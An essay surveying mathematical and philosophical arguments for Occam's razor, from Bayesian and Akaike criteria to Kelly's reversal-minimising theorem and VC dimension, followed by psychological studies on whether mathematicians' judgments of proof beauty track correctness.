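Psychologists have used Occam's razor both to justify saying nothing about unneeded hypotheses and to justify denying them. B. F. Skinner argued that claims about inner states add nothing to the link between stimulus and response, which supports saying nothing about them. C. Lloyd Morgan went further with his canon, from the early days of animal psychology, which was to deny an animal a higher mental faculty whenever a lower one would explain its behaviour. Denying the faculty needs a separate argument, and Morgan thought Darwin's theory of evolution supplied it.

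Rival scientific theories usually contradict each other, as Kepler's elliptical orbits contradicted circular ones, so the rule doesn't rank them. Where one hypothesis does entail another, the rule can even favour the more complex one. Every straight line is also a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx² with c equal to zero, so "the points lie on a line" cannot be more probable than "the points lie on some curve of that form". Karl Popper made this kind of objection to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who had proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should start with higher probabilities. Jeffreys's defenders can restrict the comparison to curves where c isn't zero. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, so the rule no longer favours either.

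The rule does apply to informal arguments. If one argument needs only three of the five premises that another uses, it is less likely to rest on a false premise. But if its three premises are different from the other argument's, the number of premises alone doesn't show which argument is more likely to rest on a false one.

### The penalty for flexibility

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to prefer a simple hypothesis over a more flexible one that fits the data equally well. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets a particular sequence containing five heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that its chance p of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before the tosses.

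A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. For the unknown bias, we have to average over all the values of p. If the sequence contains h heads, the average is

∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʰ dp = h!(10 − h)!/11!

With five heads, this comes to 1/2772. The data are therefore 2.7 times as probable if the coin is fair. Other results give different ratios:

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Data favour |
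|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

Someone who began with even odds would be 73% confident the coin is fair after five heads, and about 10% confident after nine.

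In the row for seven heads, a coin with p = 0.7 would produce the sequence with a probability of about 1/450, more than twice the fair coin's figure. But the flexible hypothesis also allows values such as p = 0.1 and p = 0.99, which make the sequence very improbable and lower the hypothesis's average. The fair coin therefore gives the sequence a slightly higher probability than the flexible hypothesis does, even though the flexible hypothesis can fit the data better.

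The penalty depends on how widely the flexible hypothesis spreads its predictions, so counting adjustable parameters isn't enough to measure it. If p must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, the hypothesis still has one adjustable parameter, but the fair coin's advantage after five heads in ten flips falls from 2.7 to about 1.07.

Kelly states the general argument and then attacks it. Let a simple theory S be true in only one way, and a complex theory C in any of k ways. Give each theory half of the initial probability, and divide C's half equally among its k versions. If the evidence rules out everything except S and one version of C, and both of these fit it perfectly, the odds are

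(1/2) ÷ (1/2k) = k to 1 in favour of S.

Kelly objects that S wins only because each version of C started with less probability than S. If S and every version of C started with equal probability, S would gain nothing. Treating the theories equally means treating their versions unequally, and vice versa. Similarly, if "blue" and "not blue" are equally probable, yellow gets less probability than blue because it shares "not blue" with the other colors.

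A coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 gives a sequence with five heads almost exactly the same probability as a fair coin does, so the data can't explain a preference for exactly 0.5. That preference comes from placing half of the initial probability on that single value. This is reasonable for coins, since mints make them nearly symmetrical, but a physicist with a new theory rarely has comparable background knowledge.

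Part of the argument survives the objection. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the 1,024 possible sequences must add up to one, so a hypothesis that could accommodate every sequence can't make all of them probable. When a hypothesis makes a risky prediction, success counts in its favor and failure counts heavily against it, as nine heads count against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. This is a reason to value hypotheses that rule things out, which are often simple but needn't be.

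### Predicting well with a false theory

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike approached simplicity through prediction. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit chance irregularities in the data, which statisticians call overfitting, and those irregularities won't recur. In 1973 Akaike proposed a score that corrects for this:

AIC = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameter values) − number of parameters

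Each fitted parameter makes a model look better on the data in hand than it will on new data of the same kind, by roughly one unit of natural log-likelihood on average, so Akaike subtracts one unit per parameter. Statisticians often multiply the result by −2, in which case lower scores are better.

For the ten tosses, the fair coin has no adjustable parameter and scores log(1/1024), or −6.93, whatever the outcome. With five heads, the best value of p is 0.5, so the flexible model fits equally well but scores −7.93 after its penalty. With nine heads, the best value is 0.9, and the flexible model scores higher, at −4.25. From five to seven heads the fair coin has the higher score, and from eight the flexible model does. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation, but the criterion requires no prior probabilities.

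Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into philosophy in 1994. It gave them a reason to care about simplicity without assuming that nature is simple. But the reason concerns predictive accuracy, and a false hypothesis can predict better than a true one. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.55. Someone who wrongly assumes it is fair is off by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. Someone who correctly leaves the bias open and estimates it from ten tosses has an average squared error of about 0.025, ten times as large. The true hypothesis starts to predict better only after about a hundred tosses.

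Kelly likewise argues that a scientist who knew the true but complicated theory might still predict better with an oversimplified one. The true theory would remain valuable for other purposes, such as working out what would happen if someone intervened. Kelly also describes a problem in which a scientist must determine which parts of a two-part average are zero. Even when both are zero, AIC doesn't reliably settle on that simplest answer, however much data the scientist collects. Akaike's result is therefore about prediction and doesn't support the claim that a simple theory is true.

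Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reports a consensus that lessons from such criteria are limited, and that AIC won't explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy. Sterkenburg also discusses the subfamily problem, a difficulty that Forster and Sober raised themselves. After the ten tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. This proposal has no adjustable parameters and gives the data a probability of one, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

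Sterkenburg, discussing a related method, answers that such guarantees apply to hypotheses chosen before the data come in. Nobody had reason beforehand to single out that sequence from the other 1,023. This seems right, but it means a reader can't tell whether a hypothesis deserves credit for simplicity without knowing when its author chose it.

### Short descriptions

The most ambitious argument applies to every hypothesis that a computer can represent. Its practical form is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed. We choose the hypothesis H that minimises

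length of H + length of the data D when encoded with the help of H

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, while the shortest way to describe a million random digits is usually to list them. A more complicated hypothesis is justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own extra length.

Ray Solomonoff turned a similar idea into a prior probability. He gave each program for a universal computer (one that can run any program) a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. The prior weight of a string of data is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. A hypothesis that takes 50 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 60.

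Probability theory gives some reason to favor simpler hypotheses, if each hypothesis is written as a program and shorter programs count as simpler. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of any given length. Their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so any prior over all of them must eventually give very little probability to the long ones. But this constrains only programs beyond some length, and a prior could still give a particular 10,000-bit hypothesis a probability of one half.

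A larger difficulty is that length, as noted earlier, depends on the language. The standard reply is a theorem. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in two universal languages, then

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

where c doesn't depend on x. The proof is short. Write an interpreter for the second language in the first, then attach the shortest program from the second. The total length is K₂(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is c. The same holds in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant.

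With enough data, capturing a real regularity will save far more than c bits, so both languages will favour hypotheses that capture it. With less data, the theorem helps very little. If c is 1,000 bits, the two languages can disagree about a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Kelly adds that the constants have no upper limit, so anyone can reverse a ranking by choosing a suitable language.

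The philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown that ordinary language raises the same problem. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", because the second implies a change of colour at t. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to describe green emeralds as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so to that speaker "all emeralds are green" implies the change.

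Kelly argues that which hypothesis looks simpler can depend on how a laboratory instrument records colours. A prior that favours repetitive strings will favour "always green" if the instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, but "always grue" if it records grue as 0 and bleen as 1. The colour of emeralds doesn't depend on how an instrument labels it, so Kelly concludes that a preference resting on such conventions can't indicate the truth.

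One could reply that scientists kept terms such as "mass" and "charge" because these had been useful, so a theory that is short in their vocabulary resembles theories that have worked. That may be a good reason to trust brevity in an established field. But as in McAllister's account of taste, the support comes from the field's past successes and weakens when scientists move to an unfamiliar subject.

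### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly defends Ockham's razor but gives up the idea that simplicity indicates truth. In some inquiries, any of several methods will eventually lead a scientist to the right answer. Kelly asks which of those methods gets there with the fewest reversals of opinion in the worst case.

*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) illustrates the argument with emeralds. In the example, either all emeralds are green, or all are "grue", meaning green until some unknown time t and blue afterwards. A scientist who follows the razor says "green" until a blue emerald turns up, then says "grue, with the change at that time", and so changes answer at most once. Another scientist starts by saying that the change will come in 2050. If green emeralds keep appearing after that date, this scientist must eventually switch to "green", and if a blue one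 then appears in 2060, must switch again.

The second scientist might be lucky, because the change might come in 2050. But nobody knows that in advance, and the second scientist's worst case is two reversals, compared with one for the first. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general version using three measures: how many times a scientist adopts a false answer, how many reversals the scientist makes, and when those reversals occur. A method does as well as possible on these measures in the worst case if, and only if, it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps that theory while it remains the simplest. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, study methods that involve chance.

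Kelly also has an answer to the problem of language. In his framework, a theory's complexity reflects how many times new evidence could make a scientist investigating a given question reverse their conclusion. Renaming the colours doesn't change that number. Complexity does depend on the question, though, and the notes on simplicity in *Occam's Razor* describe Kelly and colleagues' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" as less than compelling, but probably fixable.

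Kelly concedes that "Simplicity doesn't indicate the truth, but it minimizes reversals along the way." Fitzpatrick thinks the argument leaves out too much. On the last day of 2049, both scientists have seen the same green emeralds, and Kelly's theorem gives neither of them any reason to expect that the next day's emerald will be green. People bet their lives on such predictions when they board aircraft or take medicines. They want grounds for confidence in the theory they are using, and knowing that its discoverers followed an efficient method doesn't provide them.

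Kelly replies that efficient inquiry requires scientists to believe the theories they select, since someone who never commits to a theory never reaches a settled true belief. This justifies believing a theory as part of a long inquiry, but it doesn't make the theory more probable today. It therefore gives a reader no likelihood ratio for updating the odds that the theory is true.

### Choosing from a limited set

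Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones, gives the razor a different basis. In the simplest case, a researcher lists N candidate rules before seeing any data. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of cases has less than a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, about 1 in 29,000, of getting 200 random cases right. The chance that any such rule on the list gets all 200 right is therefore at most N × 0.95²⁰⁰. This limit is 3.5% for 1,000 rules, but for a million rules it is above one and so provides no guarantee.

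Few rules have short descriptions, so a short rule that passes is unlikely to have passed by luck. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a result of this kind in a 1987 paper called "Occam's razor". But the calculation depends only on how many rules are on the list. Sterkenburg (2023) points out, in an earlier paper also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, that a list of 1,000 extremely long rules has the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 short ones, provided the researcher writes it before looking at the data.

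Sterkenburg therefore defends simplicity as a property of sets of rules, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This captures how many different patterns a set of rules could fit. Suppose some points on a page are each labelled "yes" or "no". A set of rules "shatters" those points if it contains, for every possible labelling, a rule that reproduces it. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the set can shatter. Straight lines can separate three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but they can't separate four points in all sixteen ways, wherever the points are placed, so their VC dimension is three.

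VC dimension can disagree sharply with parameter counts. The curves y = sin(ax) have one adjustable parameter, but with large enough values of a they can separate any number of suitably chosen points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. A set of ten extremely wiggly curves has a very low VC dimension because there are only ten of them. VC dimension also stays the same when the same rules are described in another language, which is its main advantage over description length.

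For a set with VC dimension d and a random sample of m cases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule in the set satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the sample + C√((d − log δ)/m)

where C is a constant. A smaller d gives a tighter guarantee. But a small set may contain no good rule at all, and choosing a set that does requires knowledge of the subject. So-called no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning method fails in some situations where another succeeds. The guarantee is therefore that a learner will probably find nearly the best rule in the chosen set, however good or bad that is.

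In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends the argument to researchers who can't commit to one small set of rules. They arrange several sets in order of increasing VC dimension, then choose the rule with the lowest total of sample error plus a penalty for the set it comes from. This is a form of regularisation, the standard practice of trading some fit for simplicity.

The penalty helps only if the good rules are in the early sets, but Sterkenburg argues that it is a good bet even if the researcher doesn't assume that the world is simple, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. Consider 100 nested sets, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th set, the bound on the learner's extra error is about half what it would be without the penalty. If the best rule appears only in the 100th set, the bound is two or three per cent higher than it would be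 without the penalty.

A low error for a rule from an early set suggests that the ordering suits the problem. If the error is high, or the chosen rule comes from one of the last sets, the researcher may need to go back and choose different sets.

This defence seems more convincing than the earlier ones because it explains why a researcher should prefer simplicity without assuming that simplicity is a sign of truth. But it applies only when new cases come from the same source as old ones and the goal is accurate prediction. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the mathematics doesn't completely rule out some other method with equally good guarantees. And since the researcher decides how to order the sets, the theory can't establish that a linear rule is always preferable to a quadratic one, or how simple any individual rule is.

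### The success of very complex models

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) asks whether scientists should still prefer simple models when very complex ones have done so well. Its examples of complex models include machine-learning systems that predict protein shapes and climate forecasts that combine dozens of models from different research groups.

Dubova and colleagues separate two kinds of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. It is parsimonious by constraints if it could fit only a few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, which Dirac found too ugly to believe, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. They also mention a model that is the reverse, because it has a single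 parameter but can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

Their most surprising evidence is double descent. As a modeller adds parameters, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as the theory of overfitting predicts. But when the number of parameters goes well past the number of data points, the error can fall again. In one demonstration, researchers generated data from a cubic curve and fitted polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000. The cubic did well, as expected, but so did the polynomial of degree 1,000.

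This result challenges the use of parameter counts to forecast accuracy. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has 997 more coefficients than a cubic, so Akaike's penalty would be 997 units larger, although both predict well. The result also weakens the classical learning-theory argument, because the guarantees are too weak to be useful for such flexible models, and the models succeed without any explicit penalty. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and leaves it for later work. A common explanation is that the fitting procedure favours smooth, well-behaved solutions, so simplicity comes from the procedure rather than the parameter count. Whether neural networks have a similar bias is a separate empirical question.

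Double descent leaves the other arguments largely unaffected. The probability rule about conjunctions is a theorem. The Bayesian penalty falls on hypotheses that spread their predictions widely, so a model with millions of parameters can avoid most of it if its prior makes definite predictions. Solomonoff's prior was already open to the objection about language, and double descent doesn't change that.

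Dubova and colleagues recommend sometimes working from complex models to simple ones, the opposite of the direction Kelly advises. In one study, psychologists fitted a large machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions and used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. This is consistent with Kelly's advice, because the psychologists used the large model to find patterns and didn't have to believe it was the true theory. Kelly's theorem is about reversals of belief, and discarding a tool isn't one.

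In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, Winsberg draws the stronger conclusion that there is no reason to expect simple theories to cover all of reality. Newton could ignore the individual atoms in a planet, but a protein's shape depends on many atomic forces that act at roughly the same scale, so no short set of laws leads from its sequence to its shape. This is a good argument against assuming that every subject has a simple theory, but it doesn't show that a scientist should ignore simplicity when two hypotheses about proteins fit the same data. Dubova and colleagues also give cases where the complex approach gained little, such as predicting reoffending, where there is little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few important variables. They conclude that the value of parsimony depends on the purpose and on whether the simplifying assumptions are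 sound.

### From a measure to an impression

Someone who feels that a hypothesis is simple hasn't calculated any of these quantities. The mathematics can support that feeling only as far as the feeling agrees with the relevant measure, and there are several reasons to expect the two to disagree.

The reader usually sees only the finished hypothesis, not how the author chose it. "This coin lands heads 90% of the time" sounds as simple as "this coin is fair", but if the author chose 90% after seeing nine heads in ten tosses, the hypothesis has a fitted parameter that the wording doesn't show. The same happens on a larger scale when an author tries many ideas and reports one. If 1,000 one-line formulas each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the data by luck, there is a 63% chance at least one will fit. That formula will look just as simple as one the author proposed before seeing the data.

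A hypothesis may also seem simple because of a feature that doesn't make it more likely to be true. The formula y = sin(ax) is short and familiar, but it can fit almost any data. Goodman's emeralds example shows that familiarity alone can make one hypothesis seem simpler than another. Two careful readers can also disagree about which hypothesis is simpler because they are considering different kinds of simplicity. In experiments, chimpanzees competing with people for food choose actions that the people can't see. Some psychologists think it is simpler to suppose that chimpanzees only respond to behaviour, since this attributes fewer abilities to them. Others think it is simpler to suppose that they understand what people see, since this one ability explains many experiments. Sober uses the dispute to show that notions of parsimony can conflict.

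Overfitting is not a risk for proofs, because a proof isn't fitted to noisy data. Researchers would need to measure directly whether proofs with fewer steps are more often correct.

Instead of relying on a feeling of simplicity, a judge of a hypothesis about the world can ask what results would have counted against it, how many alternatives the author tried, and whether the author fixed the details before seeing the data. These questions have definite answers. If the judge has already worked out how probable each hypothesis made the data, as in the table of coin tosses, the result already includes the penalty for flexibility. Adding a bonus because the fair coin feels simpler would count the same advantage twice.

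## Do people's judgments of elegance track correctness?

Psychologists can test how often people's impressions of elegance are right by showing them correct and incorrect work and recording which they favour. Mathematics alone can't establish this, and neither can physicists' stories about beautiful theories.

The answer matters for AI because language models first learn what counts as elegant from people. Some of their training text praises arguments as elegant or dismisses them as clumsy, and reward models learn from people's preferences. If people find correct arguments more elegant than incorrect ones, a model that imitates them could pick up a useful sign of correctness, but it could instead learn to favour what is easy to read if that is mostly what people prefer.

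The evidence is limited. Researchers who study mathematical taste have mostly asked about published proofs, nearly all of which are correct. They have learned what mathematicians mean by "beautiful", how much mathematicians agree and what influences their judgments, but not how often incorrect proofs also seem beautiful. Some simpler experiments did include wrong answers.

### Ease and truth

In two experiments, psychologists showed people additions with dot patterns instead of numerals and asked them to decide quickly whether each one was correct. People judged more of the additions correct when the patterns were symmetrical.

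People accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect additions when the dots were symmetrical, so they seem to have treated symmetry itself as a sign of correctness. If symmetry had helped them to count or estimate the dots, they should have accepted more of the correct additions and fewer of the incorrect ones.

Some invented figures illustrate how symmetry could make people's acceptance of an addition weaker evidence that it is correct. Suppose people accept 70% of correct additions and 40% of incorrect ones when the dots are irregular. Their acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If symmetry raises both figures by ten points, to 80% and 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6.

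The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a mind takes something in. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper that revises the theory, separates perceptual ease, such as recognising a shape, from conceptual ease, which concerns meaning. Schwarz (2023) argues that people rely on the feeling of ease to judge both beauty and truth. Something that is easy to process is therefore likely to seem both beautiful and true, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant.

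The colour of print can affect whether people judge a statement true, even though it is irrelevant to whether the statement is true. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues*, Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true.

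A reader who finds a proof elegant and also feels sure it is correct may not have two independent pieces of evidence, because the same feeling of ease could produce both judgments.

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend using fluency to judge whether a statement is true. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so they argue that ease is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

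For example, suppose someone has seen 40 of 100 true statements and 10 of 100 false ones. If only the familiar statements feel easy, ease has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 10%, or 4, in favor of truth. Someone who reads an unreliable newspaper might instead have seen 10 of the true statements and 40 of the false ones. The ratio is then 0.25, so ease is evidence that a statement is false. If the pool isn't evenly split, a true majority among familiar statements may not be enough to make ease evidence of truth. True statements have to be more common among the familiar ones than among the rest.

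When a mathematician reads a proof in a familiar field, the ease of reading it is probably some evidence that it is correct, because most textbook proofs are correct and a proof that resembles them is easy to read. Ease is not good evidence when it comes from something else, such as the colour of the ink, or when the writer has learned the textbook style without learning to avoid mistakes.

Ease of reading offers little help with claims that are new to the reader. In one set of experiments, people found true calculations easier to read than false ones, which suggests that ease can carry information about truth. But when they didn't know whether the information was true, ease matched what they believed rather than what was true. Someone checking an unfamiliar proof needs a signal that doesn't depend on what they already believe.

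### What mathematicians mean by "beautiful"

Judging dots quickly is very different from judging proofs. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) asked 255 mathematicians, including 146 PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale.

Inglis and Aberdein used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They found four dimensions along which proofs seem to vary: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group consisted of words like "careless" and "flimsy", which the mathematicians rarely thought accurate, so Inglis and Aberdein didn't count it as a dimension. The five groups together accounted for about 45% of the variation in the ratings.

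"Beautiful" belonged to the aesthetics dimension, and "simple" belonged to the low end of the intricacy dimension. The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Precise | 0.28 |
| Rigorous | 0.22 |
| Accurate | 0.21 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Difficult | 0.08 |
| Ugly | −0.48 |

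The correlation for "simple" is too small to distinguish from zero, and "elegant" had a correlation of only 0.15 with "simple". The mathematician Michael Atiyah had called elegance and simplicity "more or less synonymous", and McAllister had written that mathematicians find a proof beautiful when it is brief and simple. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people may mistakenly equate beauty with simplicity because simple things are easier to remember, so a simple proof tends to come to mind when they try to think of a beautiful one.

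If mathematicians' sense of beauty has little to do with simplicity, the formal arguments for Occam's razor give little reason to treat that sense as evidence of correctness, even where those arguments apply.

"Rigorous" and "accurate" come closest to meaning "correct", and their correlations with "beautiful" are weak. A correlation of 0.22 means one rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The true link could be stronger, because few published proofs are seriously wrong, so the mathematicians had little variation in accuracy to report. It could also be weaker, because someone who likes a proof may rate it highly on every good quality. The ratings also record only how rigorous a proof seemed, and nobody checked the proofs themselves.

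### One proof, many verdicts

The survey couldn't show whether mathematicians agree, since each had a different proof in mind. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein therefore gave 112 mathematicians the same proof. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler had called it "simply the best" in their anthology *Proofs from THE BOOK*, which was inspired by Erdős's idea of God's book of perfect proofs.

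The theorem states that for any finite set of points in the plane that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with a point P in the set and a line L that passes through at least two of the points but not through P, chosen so that the distance between P and L is the smallest among all such pairs.

Suppose L contained three or more of the points. Drop a perpendicular from P to L. At least two of the points on L lie on the same side of the perpendicular's foot, though one of them may be at the foot itself. Draw a new line through P and whichever of these two is farther from the foot. The other one is closer to the new line than P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L. So L contains exactly two of the points.

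The mathematicians rated how well the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking" described the proof, giving an aesthetic score from 4 to 20. 31.5% scored it above the midpoint of 12, and 60.4% scored it below. Neither their field nor their career stage reliably predicted their scores.

The mathematicians also disagreed about the proof's precision. Inglis and Aberdein sorted them into three groups by how they rated it. One group, of 51 people, rated the proof highly for aesthetics, precision and utility. The other two groups, 61 people in all, gave it low average ratings for both aesthetics and precision, although the proof is correct.

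In this experiment, anyone who took a low aesthetic score as a sign of error would usually have been wrong. Whether a high score is evidence of correctness also depends on how often incorrect proofs score high, and the experiment included no incorrect proofs. If 31.5% of mathematicians' ratings were typically above the midpoint for correct proofs and only 20% were for incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, and a high score would be weak evidence of correctness. If the figure for incorrect proofs were 50%, the ratio would be about 0.6, and a high score would be weak evidence of error.

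### The influence of other people's opinions

If mathematicians disagree this much in private, it is odd that they seem to agree in public, for instance in prize citations. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein tested whether mathematicians influence each other's judgments. They gave the same proof to a new group of mathematicians, told about half that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and analysed 194 responses.

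Pure mathematicians who knew the source gave the proof an average aesthetic score of 12.69, compared with 10.55 for those who didn't. The difference was 2.15 points on a scale with a range of 16 points (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 3.58). Applied mathematicians showed no such effect, scoring the proof 10.43 when they knew the source and 10.81 when they didn't.

Inglis and Aberdein think the applied mathematicians were less familiar with Erdős's book, so its name meant little to them. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure familiarity, and the statistical evidence that the two groups differ is modest (p = 0.032). The source had no clear effect on ratings of precision, intricacy or utility, so the pure mathematicians weren't more impressed with the proof in every way.

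A reader who hears several mathematicians call a proof beautiful should ask whether they reached that view separately, because their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have all read the same prize citation.

### Agreement between Britain and China

Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, reached a more encouraging result with a different method. They asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates to choose the more beautiful of two equations. Each participant made 20 comparisons from a set of 20 equations.

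Sa and colleagues turned the choices into a score for each equation. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.78 with the students'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs and ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes highest. The researchers repeatedly split these judges into random halves and compared the halves' scores. The average correlation was 0.64, slightly lower than for equations.

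The conflict with the earlier studies may arise because people use rating scales differently. If one mathematician scores three proofs 16, 13 and 10, and another scores them 11, 8 and 5, they give every proof a different score but rank the proofs in the same order. Asking them to compare the proofs directly would reveal this shared ranking. Some of the mathematicians who gave the *BOOK* proof a low score might likewise have preferred it to most other proofs.

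But Sa and colleagues' correlations compare groups, and differences between individuals partly cancel out in a group's scores. The scores still indicate how much individuals differed. They come from the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a chance of preference, using the same formula as the reward models described earlier. For British mathematicians, the fifth-ranked equation scored 0.665 and the twelfth −0.346, so the model predicts that they would prefer the twelfth in about 27% of choices between the two.

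The same person's judgments can also change over time. Sa and colleagues cite an earlier brain-imaging study in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations for beauty, then rated them again two or three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61.

Sa and colleagues also found a link between beauty and simplicity. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters in an equation lowered its predicted beauty score by 0.89, almost a quarter of the range between the most and least beautiful equations. The effect was smaller for students, and smaller still and not statistically significant for Chinese mathematicians. This doesn't directly contradict Inglis and Aberdein, who studied proofs and let mathematicians decide what "simple" meant.

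*What is mathematical beauty?* (Sa, 2024), a doctoral thesis that used the same comparison method, concludes that mathematicians and students generally agree in their judgments of beauty but seem to disagree about the criteria. Even people without mathematical training agree to some extent. *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2019) found that laypeople judged the beauty of mathematical arguments mainly by how elegant, profound and clear they seemed. Clarity is a merit in an argument, but it is similar to ease of understanding, which can mislead.

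People can agree about what is elegant and still be wrong about what is correct. Astronomers around 1600 largely, and wrongly, agreed that circles were the proper paths for planets. The people in the dot experiments shared a preference for symmetry, which made them accept more incorrect sums. A model trained on the comparisons that Sa and colleagues collected could learn to predict mathematicians' preferences quite well, but it would learn nothing from those comparisons about how to recognise a false proof, because the judges never saw one.

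### Feeling that one understands

The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota linked beauty to knowledge without appealing to simplicity. He thought that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. Checking each step shows that a theorem is true, but an enlightening proof also shows how the theorem fits with others and why it matters. Rota said mathematicians dislike that enlightenment comes in degrees, so they talk about beauty instead, which he called a "copout".

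If Rota is right, a judgment of beauty could be useful evidence, because a reader who understands how a proof works is more likely to notice an error in it. The correlation of 0.57 between "beautiful" and "enlightening" in Inglis and Aberdein's survey fits his view. But mathematicians who call a proof enlightening are reporting a feeling of understanding, and the survey didn't test whether they actually understood the proof.

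Kinnear and Inglis tested this in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* with 146 second-year students at a British university. The students read Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any list of such numbers written as decimals, one can build a new number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete. (The full proof takes care of numbers with two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999….) Mathematicians often cite this proof as a model of beauty.

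The students rated the proof with the same four aesthetic adjectives, then said how well they understood it. They also took a 12-question comprehension test and wrote a summary of up to 40 words. Ten PhD students compared the summaries in pairs to produce a score for each.

| Measure of understanding | Correlation with aesthetic rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
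| Comprehension test | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Written summary | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |

Students who thought they understood the proof tended to find it somewhat more beautiful, but those whose test and summary scores showed that they understood it did not. The students' reports of their understanding were partly accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 with test scores. But among students with similar test and summary scores, those who reported more understanding still gave higher aesthetic ratings. The link between reported understanding and beauty therefore seems to come from something other than demonstrated understanding.

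This could be an effect of mood. In *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, Inglis (2026) suggests that a pleasing or impressive proof may create a sense of understanding, whether or not that sense is accurate. Alternatively, students who already liked the subject may have given higher ratings on both questions.

Kinnear and Inglis doubt one possible defense of Rota, that beauty reflects the feeling of enlightenment even when the feeling is mistaken. Their reason is that students who reported the highest level of understanding still gave aesthetic scores ranging from 9 to 18. All three measures of understanding together explained only 7% of the variation in aesthetic ratings.

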